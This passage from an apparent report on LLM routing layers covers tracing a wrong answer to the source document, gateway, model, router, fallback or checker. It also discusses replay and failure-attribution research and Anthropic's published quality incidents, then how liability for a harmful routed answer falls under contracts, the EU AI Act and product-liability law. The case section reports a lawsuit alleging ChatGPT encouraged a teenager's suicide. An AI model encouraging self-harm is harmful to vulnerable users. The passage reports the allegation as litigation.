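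The insurer's own software also has to enforce the limits on what an agent may do. If the chatbot may only look up policies, the software should reject any call to approve a payment, whichever company's name is on the reply. The insurer should also keep passwords and keys out of prompts, because none of these tests can show whether an intermediary has copied them.

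## Finding which part caused a wrong answer

Suppose the insurer's chatbot tells a customer that her policy covers physiotherapy after her second knee operation. Three months later, she gets a $2,000 bill because an exclusion clause applies. The router had sent her question to the medium model, and a checker from another vendor had approved the answer. The insurer wants to know which part of the system to fix.

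### Possible causes and the evidence for each

| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The source document was wrong | The retrieved terms are out of date or lack the exclusion clause |
| The gateway changed or cut the prompt | The prompt that reached the model differs from the one the application sent |
| The model erred | The prompt contained the right terms, and the model often gets the same prompt wrong again |
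| The router chose badly | Another model usually answers correctly, and past results should have led the router to pick it |
| The fallback was unsuited | The log records a switch, and the usual model answers correctly where the fallback doesn't |
| The checker passed an error | The checker received the exclusion clause and still approved the answer |

The document and the prompt come first because they are quick to check and affect every model. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing systems that retrieve documents, records a failure to use the evidence only if the prompt contained everything needed for the right answer. If the exclusion clause was missing from the prompt, the insurer would learn very little from comparing models.

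A wrong answer can have several causes at once, as when a model misreads a clause and the checker then approves the mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute a failure to the step that made it inevitable. If a checker was supposed to catch the error, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered before that check. This convention works for labelling test data, but an insurer that followed it strictly would never fix the model that misread the clause.

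### Testing the router's choice

The router made a bad choice only if another model in the pool would have answered correctly and the router had enough information to prefer it. To test the first condition, the insurer can send the logged prompt ten times to each of its three models and have an employee grade the 30 answers. At the earlier prices, the calls cost 61 cents. These counts of right answers are invented:

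| | Small | Medium (answered the customer) | Large | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The large model would probably have been right |
| Result B | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The customer got one of the medium model's rare errors |
| Result C | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The whole pool struggles with this prompt |

Ten tries per model can detect only a large difference. In result A, the medium model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, and the large model's from 60% to 98%. One try per model would be nearly useless. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) warns that when the best model fails and another succeeds, the result may depend on which responses happened to be sampled. It says router research shares this weakness.

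Result A meets the first condition. For the second, the insurer has to check the router's prediction. The router had predicted a 75% chance that the medium model would be right, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it chooses that model as long as the prediction is above 70%. The insurer can grade 200 past answers for which the router made about the same prediction. If the medium model got about 150 of them right, the prediction was sound and the router followed its settings. The insurer then needs to fix $\lambda$, which set the value of a right answer about a $2,000 bill at 20 cents. If the model got only 100 right, the router's prediction was too high and it needs retraining.

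Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, state this distinction formally. Let $R_m$ be 1 if model $m$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be everything the router knows before it chooses. The best possible router picks the model with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}[R_m \mid Z]$$

which is the model's average success on requests that look the same to the router. An oracle does at least as well because it also knows which answers turned out right. With eight small open models on four benchmarks, the oracle beat the best fixed model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, but the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. This is the same model-recall failure that LLMRouterBench found, and it doesn't prove that the requests lacked the information, since a better router might have found it.

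Some router faults show up only across many requests. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers that sent almost every request to one model, because that model was the right choice for 79% of their training examples. Removing some of the routers' inputs made almost no difference. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, 39% of answers were correct with such a router, compared with about 83% for perfect routing. The insurer can check its log for this fault by seeing whether the choice of model varies with the kind of question.

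The pool of models may also be the problem. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) concludes that when a commercial router does worse than random routing, a poorly chosen pool is the more likely reason.

### Why a replay can differ from the original

Hosted models can give different answers to identical requests. When Lee repeated the 14-model test without changing anything, 106 wrong results became right. An engineer who had edited the prompt between the runs might have credited the edit with the improvement.

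*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Shah found that runs replay exactly when the model runs locally and handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. That would help the insurer only with open-weight models.

The vendor may also have changed or withdrawn the original model, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A replay on the model's successor can help the insurer test a fix, but it is poor evidence of what happened three months ago.

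Agents are harder to replay because each step affects the next. Suppose an agent reads a claim letter, wrongly decides that the treatment is covered, books it and sends a confirmation. Suppose also that the agent gets this decision wrong half the time. A replay that starts from the letter repeats the decision, so half of these replays turn out well, and reading the letter looks like part of the cause. A replay that starts from the booking always ends badly because it keeps the wrong decision.

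Shah's solution is to attribute the wrong answer to the last step from which a replay still clearly changes the outcome, which here is the decision. The software can also switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. This extends the routing test to agents, but it measures the effect of using the other model for the chosen step and every later one.

Replays can also help divide the blame between two parts. If the customer gets a wrong answer only when the model errs and the checker approves the error, fixing either one would have prevented it, so each seems fully responsible. Shah uses the *Shapley value*, which averages each part's effect over every combination of the other parts. Here it assigns half the blame to each. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91. Shah validated the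 software only on simulations like this one, where the cause was known.

An agent's replay also has to start from the same files, bookings and tool behaviour as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. Restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%. But five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the divergence.

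The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every divergence. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final grades never changed, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Still, the insurer should replay a run unchanged and compare it with the log before testing any alternative.

### How accurately models diagnose failures

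Replays take work, so researchers have tried giving a language model the record of a failed run and asking it which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this task for multi-agent systems, along with the Who&When benchmark. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the earlier paper reported finding the right step in 25.5% of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

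Newer models do better. The first two rows below give the best results from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, and the others come from Chen and colleagues' benchmark of 220 failures, TraceElephant:

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | 67% (Claude Opus 5) | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
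| Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | 82% (Claude Opus 5) | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full record | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, full record and replay | 67% | 33% |

Even the best models pick the wrong step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. The ranking of models is uncertain because the percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues tested only 28 long runs, so a single run changes a model's score by 3.6 points. TraceElephant tested older models and gave them the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, their accuracy with the full record fell to 59% for identifying the agent at fault and 26% for identifying the step.

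Completing the full record with the agents' inputs and the system's configuration raised step accuracy by 13 points, while adding replay raised it by three. Chen and colleagues also found that in at least 21% of Who&When's failures, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

Faulty documents are difficult to diagnose because they look relevant. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) changed one fact in the documents an agent retrieved, then let the agent finish the task. When the change came at the second search, a model reading the record identified that search as the source of the error in 49% of 51 failed runs. Repeating each search with clean documents identified it in 59%, which isn't a statistically clear improvement. Both methods had the correct answer, and the second also needed clean documents. The insurer has clean documents only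 if it keeps a verified copy of its current terms.

High scores on such tests can also be misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark of agent runs with planted errors. In one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. Models trained on these examples scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

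A model's diagnosis is therefore useful for deciding what to test first. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a record can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it, and that supporting a claim about the cause requires a replay with only the suspected factor changed.

### Two faults around Claude

Sometimes the fault is in the vendor's own routing. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), says this bug affected a "small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a larger share affected from August 29. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*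 (2025). The other two bugs corrupted some outputs and interfered with how the model picked its next token.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed the decline and that it took many user reports to identify the bugs. In the postmortem quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company said its evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's privacy rules limited access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce.

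Such a fault can be hard to detect from average accuracy. Suppose misrouted requests get right answers 80% of the time instead of 90%. If 16% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, Anthropic would have to grade about 5,900 answers from before the fault and 5,900 from during it. If it recorded which server produced each answer, it would need only about 200 from the faulty servers and 200 from the others.

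Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy. These are sensible changes, but the company had trouble again in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, the assistant used less reasoning by default.
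- From March 26 to April 10, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.
- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to keep answers short lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

The deletion bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find its cause. Two unrelated internal experiments had made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a customer who sent the same request directly to it would have seen nothing wrong. The bug would have been visible only in the prompt the model received, which lacked the deleted reasoning. Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from its prompt and measuring the effect of each removal. The insurer could use the same method on its own prompts.

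### What the log has to contain

| Record for each request | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Model requested, model that answered, exact versions | Whether a switch happened, and which model to replay |
| Host, server address, the vendor's ID for the response | Whether errors cluster on one host, and which call the vendor should trace |
| Router version, every model's score, $\lambda$ | Whether the router could have known |
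| Reason for each retry or switch | Whether an outage, a refusal or a budget limit triggered the fallback |
| Full prompt as sent, settings, document versions | Whether the terms were current, and whether the gateway cut anything |
| Full answer and the reason the model stopped | Whether the customer saw only part of an answer |
| Checker's version, input and verdict | Whether the checker had the evidence it needed |

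OpenTelemetry's draft standard covers much of this, including the response ID and the address of the server behind an intermediary. Its fields for a model call don't include the router's scores, the reason for a switch or the checker's verdict, so the insurer has to add them. OpenRouter records the reason a response ended both in its own format and as the host reported it, which helps identify errors in the translation between them. The insurer has to rely on the company that supplies the answering model's name to report it correctly.

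The full prompt contains the customer's medical history, and some contracts forbid vendors or intermediaries to keep such text after they have answered. The vendor then can't look up what its model received, so the insurer needs to keep its own copy for long enough to be useful. If the insurer deletes prompts after 30 days, this customer's will be gone two months before her bill arrives. Any legal duty to keep logs may require an even longer period.

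One compromise is to keep the full text of coverage questions in an encrypted store that staff can open only after a complaint, and to quickly delete questions about opening hours. Another is to keep document versions, the prompt template and a *cryptographic hash* of the prompt, a short code that changes if any character of the prompt changes. If the customer still has her message, the insurer can rebuild the prompt and check it against the hash. The hash needs protection too, because someone who knew the rest of the prompt could guess a short question and use the hash to check the guess. If neither side kept the message, the insurer can still tell which model answered and why the router chose it, but it can't replay the request.

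## Who is responsible when a routed answer causes harm

A log can show which part of a routing layer failed, but who must pay for the harm depends on the law. The rules are easiest to see in a case where someone gets hurt.

Suppose a clinic in Ireland buys a chatbot from a small software firm. A patient asks it how to take her methotrexate, an arthritis drug that is dangerous in large doses. Her record lists a dose of 15 milligrams once a week. The firm's usual model is down, so an *aggregator*, an intermediary that sells access to many vendors' models, sends her question to a second vendor's model on a cloud company's servers. That model generates instructions to take 15 milligrams every day. She follows them for a week and ends up in intensive care, with losses of $400,000. The firm had listed the second model as a fallback but never tested it on questions about doses.

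Ireland is a useful setting because it applies both EU law and common law, the body of rules that judges develop through their decisions.

### What each company owed the patient

In common law, a negligence claim requires that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The clinic owes its patients reasonable care. It could have asked the firm what happens during an outage, or had a nurse answer all questions about doses.

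Hiring a contractor may not protect the clinic from liability. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school authority could be responsible for the negligence of an independent contractor who ran its swimming lessons. Lord Sumption gave hospital patients as another example of people owed a duty that can't be delegated. UK decisions don't bind Irish courts, but Irish judges often consider them.

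The firm chose the fallback. In a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the chatbot gets 20,000 dose questions a year and the usual model is down 0.5% of the time, so the fallback answers 100 of them. If 2% of those answers are wrong and one wrong dose in 20 causes an injury like this one, the expected harm is

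$$100 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times \$400{,}000 = \$40{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

Having a nurse answer those 100 questions at $4 each would cost $400. By this test the firm was careless, even if the fallback was right 98% of the time.

The aggregator's position depends on how the switch came about:

- If the firm had listed the second model, the aggregator did what its customer asked.
- If the firm had left the choice to an automatic router, the aggregator picked the model, although the firm let it.
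- If the firm had excluded that model, the aggregator broke its customer's instructions.

In all three situations, the aggregator should pass on the prompt unchanged and name the model that answered. If its automatic router analyzes each request to pick a model, the aggregator could find it hard to argue that it can't recognize a medical question.

The host has to run the model it advertises, at the precision it declares, on the whole prompt. If the host cut off the patient's record, it may be at fault even though the model worked properly. The second vendor should test its model with reasonable care and warn buyers about its limits. One wrong answer doesn't prove that the vendor was careless, since every model makes mistakes. The evidence would be much stronger if the vendor knew its model tended to confuse weekly and daily doses and didn't warn buyers.

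### Where the contracts put the loss

The standard terms of these companies' contracts with one another also push most of the risk towards the customer. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) makes customers solely responsible for choosing models and deciding whether each one suits a "regulated, high-risk, sensitive, or customer-facing use." Under the same terms, OpenRouter may select the company that processes a customer's file on the customer's behalf.

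Large customers get somewhat better terms. OpenRouter warrants in its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) that its service will work as documented. If it switched to a model that the documentation rules out, the customer would have a claim. But the only remedy is a correction or, if OpenRouter can't fix the problem within 60 days, the right to end the contract and get back part of the prepaid fees. OpenRouter accepts responsibility for its subcontractors, but the agreement doesn't count model providers as subcontractors.

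The table compares these terms with those of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and two vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI entries combine its *Service terms* (2026) with its services agreement from May 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that a newer version of the agreement, dated January 2026, also limits liability to 12 months' payments. The last column comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims.

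| | OpenRouter, standard terms | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | None, including for third-party models | Service matches its documentation, but output may be inaccurate | None |
| Most it will normally pay the customer | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments for the service at fault | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
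| Claims it covers for the customer | None | Intellectual property claims about its own services | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Claims the customer covers for it | Any claim connected with the customer's use | Third-party claims about the customer's use | Claims about the customer's applications, content or breach of contract | Claims about the customer's inputs or prohibited uses |
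| Medical use | No promise that output is suitable | Not for clinical decisions by itself | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Customer must judge whether a human should review the output |

None of the four vendors covers the customer against a patient's injury claim. Their indemnities cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that an answer copied someone's book. That protection can weaken when a business uses several vendors, because OpenAI excludes output combined with other companies' products, and Anthropic has a similar exclusion. If a synthesizer merges GPT's and Claude's answers, either vendor could have a reason to refuse coverage.

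Suppose the clinic paid the firm $12,000 last year, the firm paid the aggregator $24,000, and the clinic's contract limits the firm's liability to a year's fees. If the aggregator uses OpenRouter's standard terms, the contracts distribute the $400,000 as follows:

| The patient wins against | Most that company can recover by contract | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | $12,000 from the firm | The clinic, $388,000 |
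| The firm | $24,000 from the aggregator | The firm, $376,000 |
| The aggregator | $400,000 from the firm | The firm, $400,000 |

Even the $24,000 is optimistic, because the terms also exclude indirect losses, and the aggregator could argue that these include a patient's injury. In the last row, a court might refuse to make the firm pay for the aggregator's own carelessness, since judges often read such clauses narrowly. The firm might also go bankrupt before paying, leaving the aggregator to cover the loss.

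The enterprise agreement also favors OpenRouter. The customer indemnifies OpenRouter, without limit, against claims arising from the customer's reliance on an answer. OpenRouter's indemnity is capped at $500,000 and doesn't cover claims that an answer infringes someone's rights.

Liability limits based on fees work especially badly for fallbacks. If the firm bought the second model directly from its vendor and used it for 0.5% of $24,000 in annual traffic, it would have paid that vendor about $120 over the past year. If the vendor's liability were limited to the past 12 months' fees, the firm could recover at most about $120, even though an untested fallback is more likely to cause harm than the usual model.

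### How a switch changes the terms

A firm that adds a fallback model may also have to comply with another vendor's terms. OpenRouter, an aggregator, requires customers to review the terms for each model before using it and to comply with them. If OpenRouter switches models during an outage, the firm may therefore become subject to different rules within seconds. For instance, Anthropic requires business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. If the firm wrote its notices for another vendor's model, they may not include this warning.

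Cloud platforms pass on vendors' terms too. Customers who use Llama models through Microsoft's Foundry must indemnify Meta, the models' developer, against third-party claims about that use. Microsoft says it hasn't evaluated models that it doesn't sell directly, including Anthropic's. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that a seller's own license may apply and that AI21 Labs sells its own models there. The firm could pay Amazon for access to a model and still find that Amazon accepts no responsibility for the model's output.

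Buyers with enough bargaining power can get better terms. In April 2026, the US General Services Administration approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for government customers. It drops the customer's general indemnity, and its limit on OpenAI's liability doesn't apply to injury or death caused by the licensor's negligence. An Irish software firm spending $24,000 a year probably couldn't negotiate either change.

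These limits don't bind the patient, who signed no contract with the aggregator, host or vendor. They affect her indirectly, because a small company that can't pass on the loss may be unable to pay it.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build, sell and use AI. It doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, but breaking it can help a patient prove her case. Most of its duties fall on two roles:

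- A *provider* develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its authority in the course of its work.

In the example, the clinic is the deployer and the software firm is the provider of the chatbot, even though other companies developed the models inside it. Each of these vendors is the provider of a general-purpose model.

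The aggregator doesn't clearly fit either role. The Act defines a distributor as someone in the supply chain who makes an AI *system* available, whereas an aggregator mainly offers access to *models*. It could count as the provider of its automatic router if the router is an AI system, but that wouldn't automatically make it the provider of the clinic's chatbot. Hosting an open-weight model doesn't by itself make a company that model's provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Lowering a model's precision falls far below that threshold, even if it makes the answers worse.

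The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device. Under EU medical device law, software that provides information for treatment decisions usually needs such an assessment. If the firm sold the chatbot for answering questions about doses, the chatbot is probably high-risk.

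### How Article 25 moves duties along the chain

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the firm sold the chatbot only for booking appointments and the clinic started using it for doses, the clinic could become the provider. It would then have to test and document the system, which few clinics are equipped to do.

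The original provider must then cooperate and share the information the new provider needs, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. OpenAI's statement that its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment may not qualify, because OpenAI also tells customers that they are responsible for complying with the law when they use its services in healthcare. This suggests that it expects some healthcare use.

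Switching to another vendor's model could also be a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. If the firm tested the fallback and included it in that assessment, switching to it is part of the approved design. Switching to an untested model that the aggregator picks by itself is much harder to defend. It is also less clear who made that modification, because the aggregator chose the model with the firm's permission.

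Article 15 of the Act lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a high-risk system robust. For the clinic, the safest plan may be a message telling the patient to call a nurse.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its components or services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement could cover the aggregator even if it is neither a provider nor a distributor. The firm couldn't learn which models might answer, or how well they handle doses, from terms that only offer the service "as is".

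### What vendors must pass on, and from when

Vendors of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limits. It must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, version, and technical requirements for integration. Vendors of free, open-source models are exempt unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

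This duty is owed to companies that intend to build the model into a system. The documentation does little to help a firm whose aggregator picks models automatically, because the firm would have to read it for every model in the pool.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
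| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

The European Commission has been able to fine the providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. If the patient is injured before August 2028, she probably can't rely on the Act's high-risk rules, although the separate rules for medical devices already apply.

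Once the high-risk rules take effect, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since a patient can have years to bring a claim.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The patient's strongest claim may come from the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product even if it took reasonable care. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A substantial modification after that date can also bring an older chatbot under the new rules. Otherwise, a chatbot supplied before then falls under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

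The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A product is *defective* if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its users and its effects when used with other products. The firm would find it hard to argue that a clinic's chatbot that mixes up days and weeks is as safe as patients are entitled to expect.

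The firm could argue that wrong information isn't a defective product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive also excludes information itself, including the content of e-books.

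The mistake is very similar to the one about methotrexate, but the firm's argument is weaker than the newspaper's because a newspaper prints what someone else wrote, while the chatbot's software produces the advice itself, and the clinic bought it to produce correct advice. A court would probably see the wrong dose as a failure of the product.

The patient can sue the firm as the manufacturer. She can also sue the manufacturer of a component whose defect made the whole product defective, and the second vendor's model is a likely candidate. The vendor has a defence if the fault lay in the firm's design, for example because the firm used a general-purpose model for doses without any check. The clinic isn't a manufacturer unless it presents itself as one, perhaps by putting its own name on the chatbot. Otherwise, the patient has to sue the clinic under national law.

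### Whether a router is a component

Under the directive, a digital service counts as a component of a product if it is integrated into or connected with the product and the product couldn't perform some function without it. The aggregator's service seems to qualify, because this chatbot can't answer without it.

The directive's introductory text excludes internet access because it is outside the manufacturer's control. The aggregator could argue that it also only carries messages, like an internet provider. That argument is stronger for an aggregator that forwards every request to the model its customer named than for a router, which, unlike an internet provider, chooses which model answers a patient's question.

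Being a component isn't enough to make the aggregator liable, since the component also has to be defective. The three versions of the switch would probably lead to different results:

| How the switch happened | Is the router likely to be defective? |
|---|---|
| The firm listed the second model | No, because it followed the firm's settings |
| The aggregator's automatic router chose the model | Possibly, if it sent a question about doses to a model that handles them badly |
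| The firm had excluded the model | Yes, because it broke a restriction meant to keep patients safe |

In the first situation, the firm can't avoid responsibility by blaming the aggregator. A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorized or consented to its supply, and the firm did so by listing the fallback. The directive's introductory text adds that a product that relies on internet access can be defective if it doesn't stay safe when the connection fails. The same reasoning should apply to a chatbot that becomes dangerous when its usual model goes down.

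In the last situation, the aggregator acted without the firm's consent, so the patient might have trouble suing the aggregator as the maker of a component within the firm's control. But the directive may treat a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. The patient could also sue for negligence.

### Evidence and joint liability

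The patient doesn't know which model answered. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as long as the order is necessary and proportionate. If a defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely.

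These rules help less if nobody kept the evidence. OpenRouter turns off prompt logging for enterprise customers by default. Microsoft doesn't share prompts or answers with the vendors of some models it hosts, so such a vendor may not learn what the patient asked until she sues. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for six months, but under the directive people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

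If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim all $400,000 from any one of them. That company can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. Contracts can't limit what a manufacturer owes the patient, but they can affect how the companies divide the payment. If the patient collects from the firm, the aggregator and vendor will cite the liability limits in their contracts. The directive also allows a small software company to agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer will waive its right to recover from the software company.

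The new rules therefore make the patient more likely to be compensated but may leave the firm with almost the same loss as before. They also apply only to products. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The clinic's position resembles the airline's in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer, which the British Columbia tribunal said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer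 about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The airline's website also contained the correct rule, so the tribunal didn't need to ask which company had built the chatbot or which model it used. The decision still shows how a customer can win against the business she dealt with without identifying the fault in the software.

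American families have brought much more serious claims against companies that make models and chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards. They claim negligence and product liability. In its November response, OpenAI denied causing his death, argued that he had misused the product, and said ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California the same month.

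The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. An American plaintiff can often support a claim of defective design by showing that a safer design was feasible, so a company that can detect dangerous conversations and has a more careful model available may have to explain why it didn't use that model. The same argument would apply to a firm that could have sent dose questions to a nurse.

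A federal court in Florida went further on the question of components in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over her son's suicide. In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app. The ruling did not decide liability, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a final judgment on the claims.

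*Garcia* would support a claim by the methotrexate patient against a vendor that had helped the firm build its chatbot, but the support would be weaker if the vendor had only sold access to a general-purpose model through an aggregator.

Warnings may protect a vendor in some cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong. But the journalist quickly established that the claim was false, and nobody relied on it. A patient who asks her clinic's chatbot what dose to take has much more reason to trust the answer.

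### The company in the middle

None of these cases involved a company that had chosen among other companies' models. The closest comparison may be *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let claims go forward that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, because the employers had allegedly let its software reject or advance applicants. The ruling suggests that a company can become responsible by taking over a customer's decision. An aggregator arguably does this when it picks the model itself instead of following the customer's list. But *Mobley* concerns discrimination law, and its reasoning may not apply to physical injuries.

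An American aggregator would probably also cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. A vendor whose model wrote the dangerous sentence would struggle to call it someone else's information, but an aggregator that passed it on unchanged has a better argument. The patient could answer that she is suing over the aggregator's own choice of model, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

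### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "many hands" in 1980 for decisions to which so many officials contribute that nobody seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described two other obstacles to accountability that appear in the cases above. People blame the computer, as Air Canada tried to do, and companies own software while refusing liability for it, as in the standard contracts.

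*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that modern AI services make the problem harder. Nissenbaum was mainly concerned with many people working on one system. In an algorithmic supply chain, separate companies produce the outcome together by exchanging data while the system runs, and nobody has to design the whole chain. The clinic's chatbot worked this way, since its usual model and its fallback came from companies that may not have known the clinic existed.

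Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see in its supply chain the *accountability horizon*. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone further away. The clinic knows the firm but probably not the host, and the vendor knows the host but not the patient. A router makes this problem worse because the chain can change from one request to the next. A clinic that checked every supplier in January might depend on a different one during an outage in March.

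They also point out that large providers can set the terms for using their services, while their customers carry much of the legal responsibility. The contracts of OpenRouter, AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description well. The firm is the company most likely to bear the patient's loss, but it has little power to inspect the models or change the terms.

### Who should bear the loss

One option is to hold the deployer, here the clinic, liable. The patient knows the clinic and wouldn't have to trace her question through four other companies. The clinic decided to use a chatbot for medical questions, can put a nurse in charge of the dangerous ones, and probably has insurance. *Moffatt* fits this approach. But the clinic can't test models it has never heard of. If it always paid, the companies that could prevent the next error most cheaply would have little financial reason to do so.

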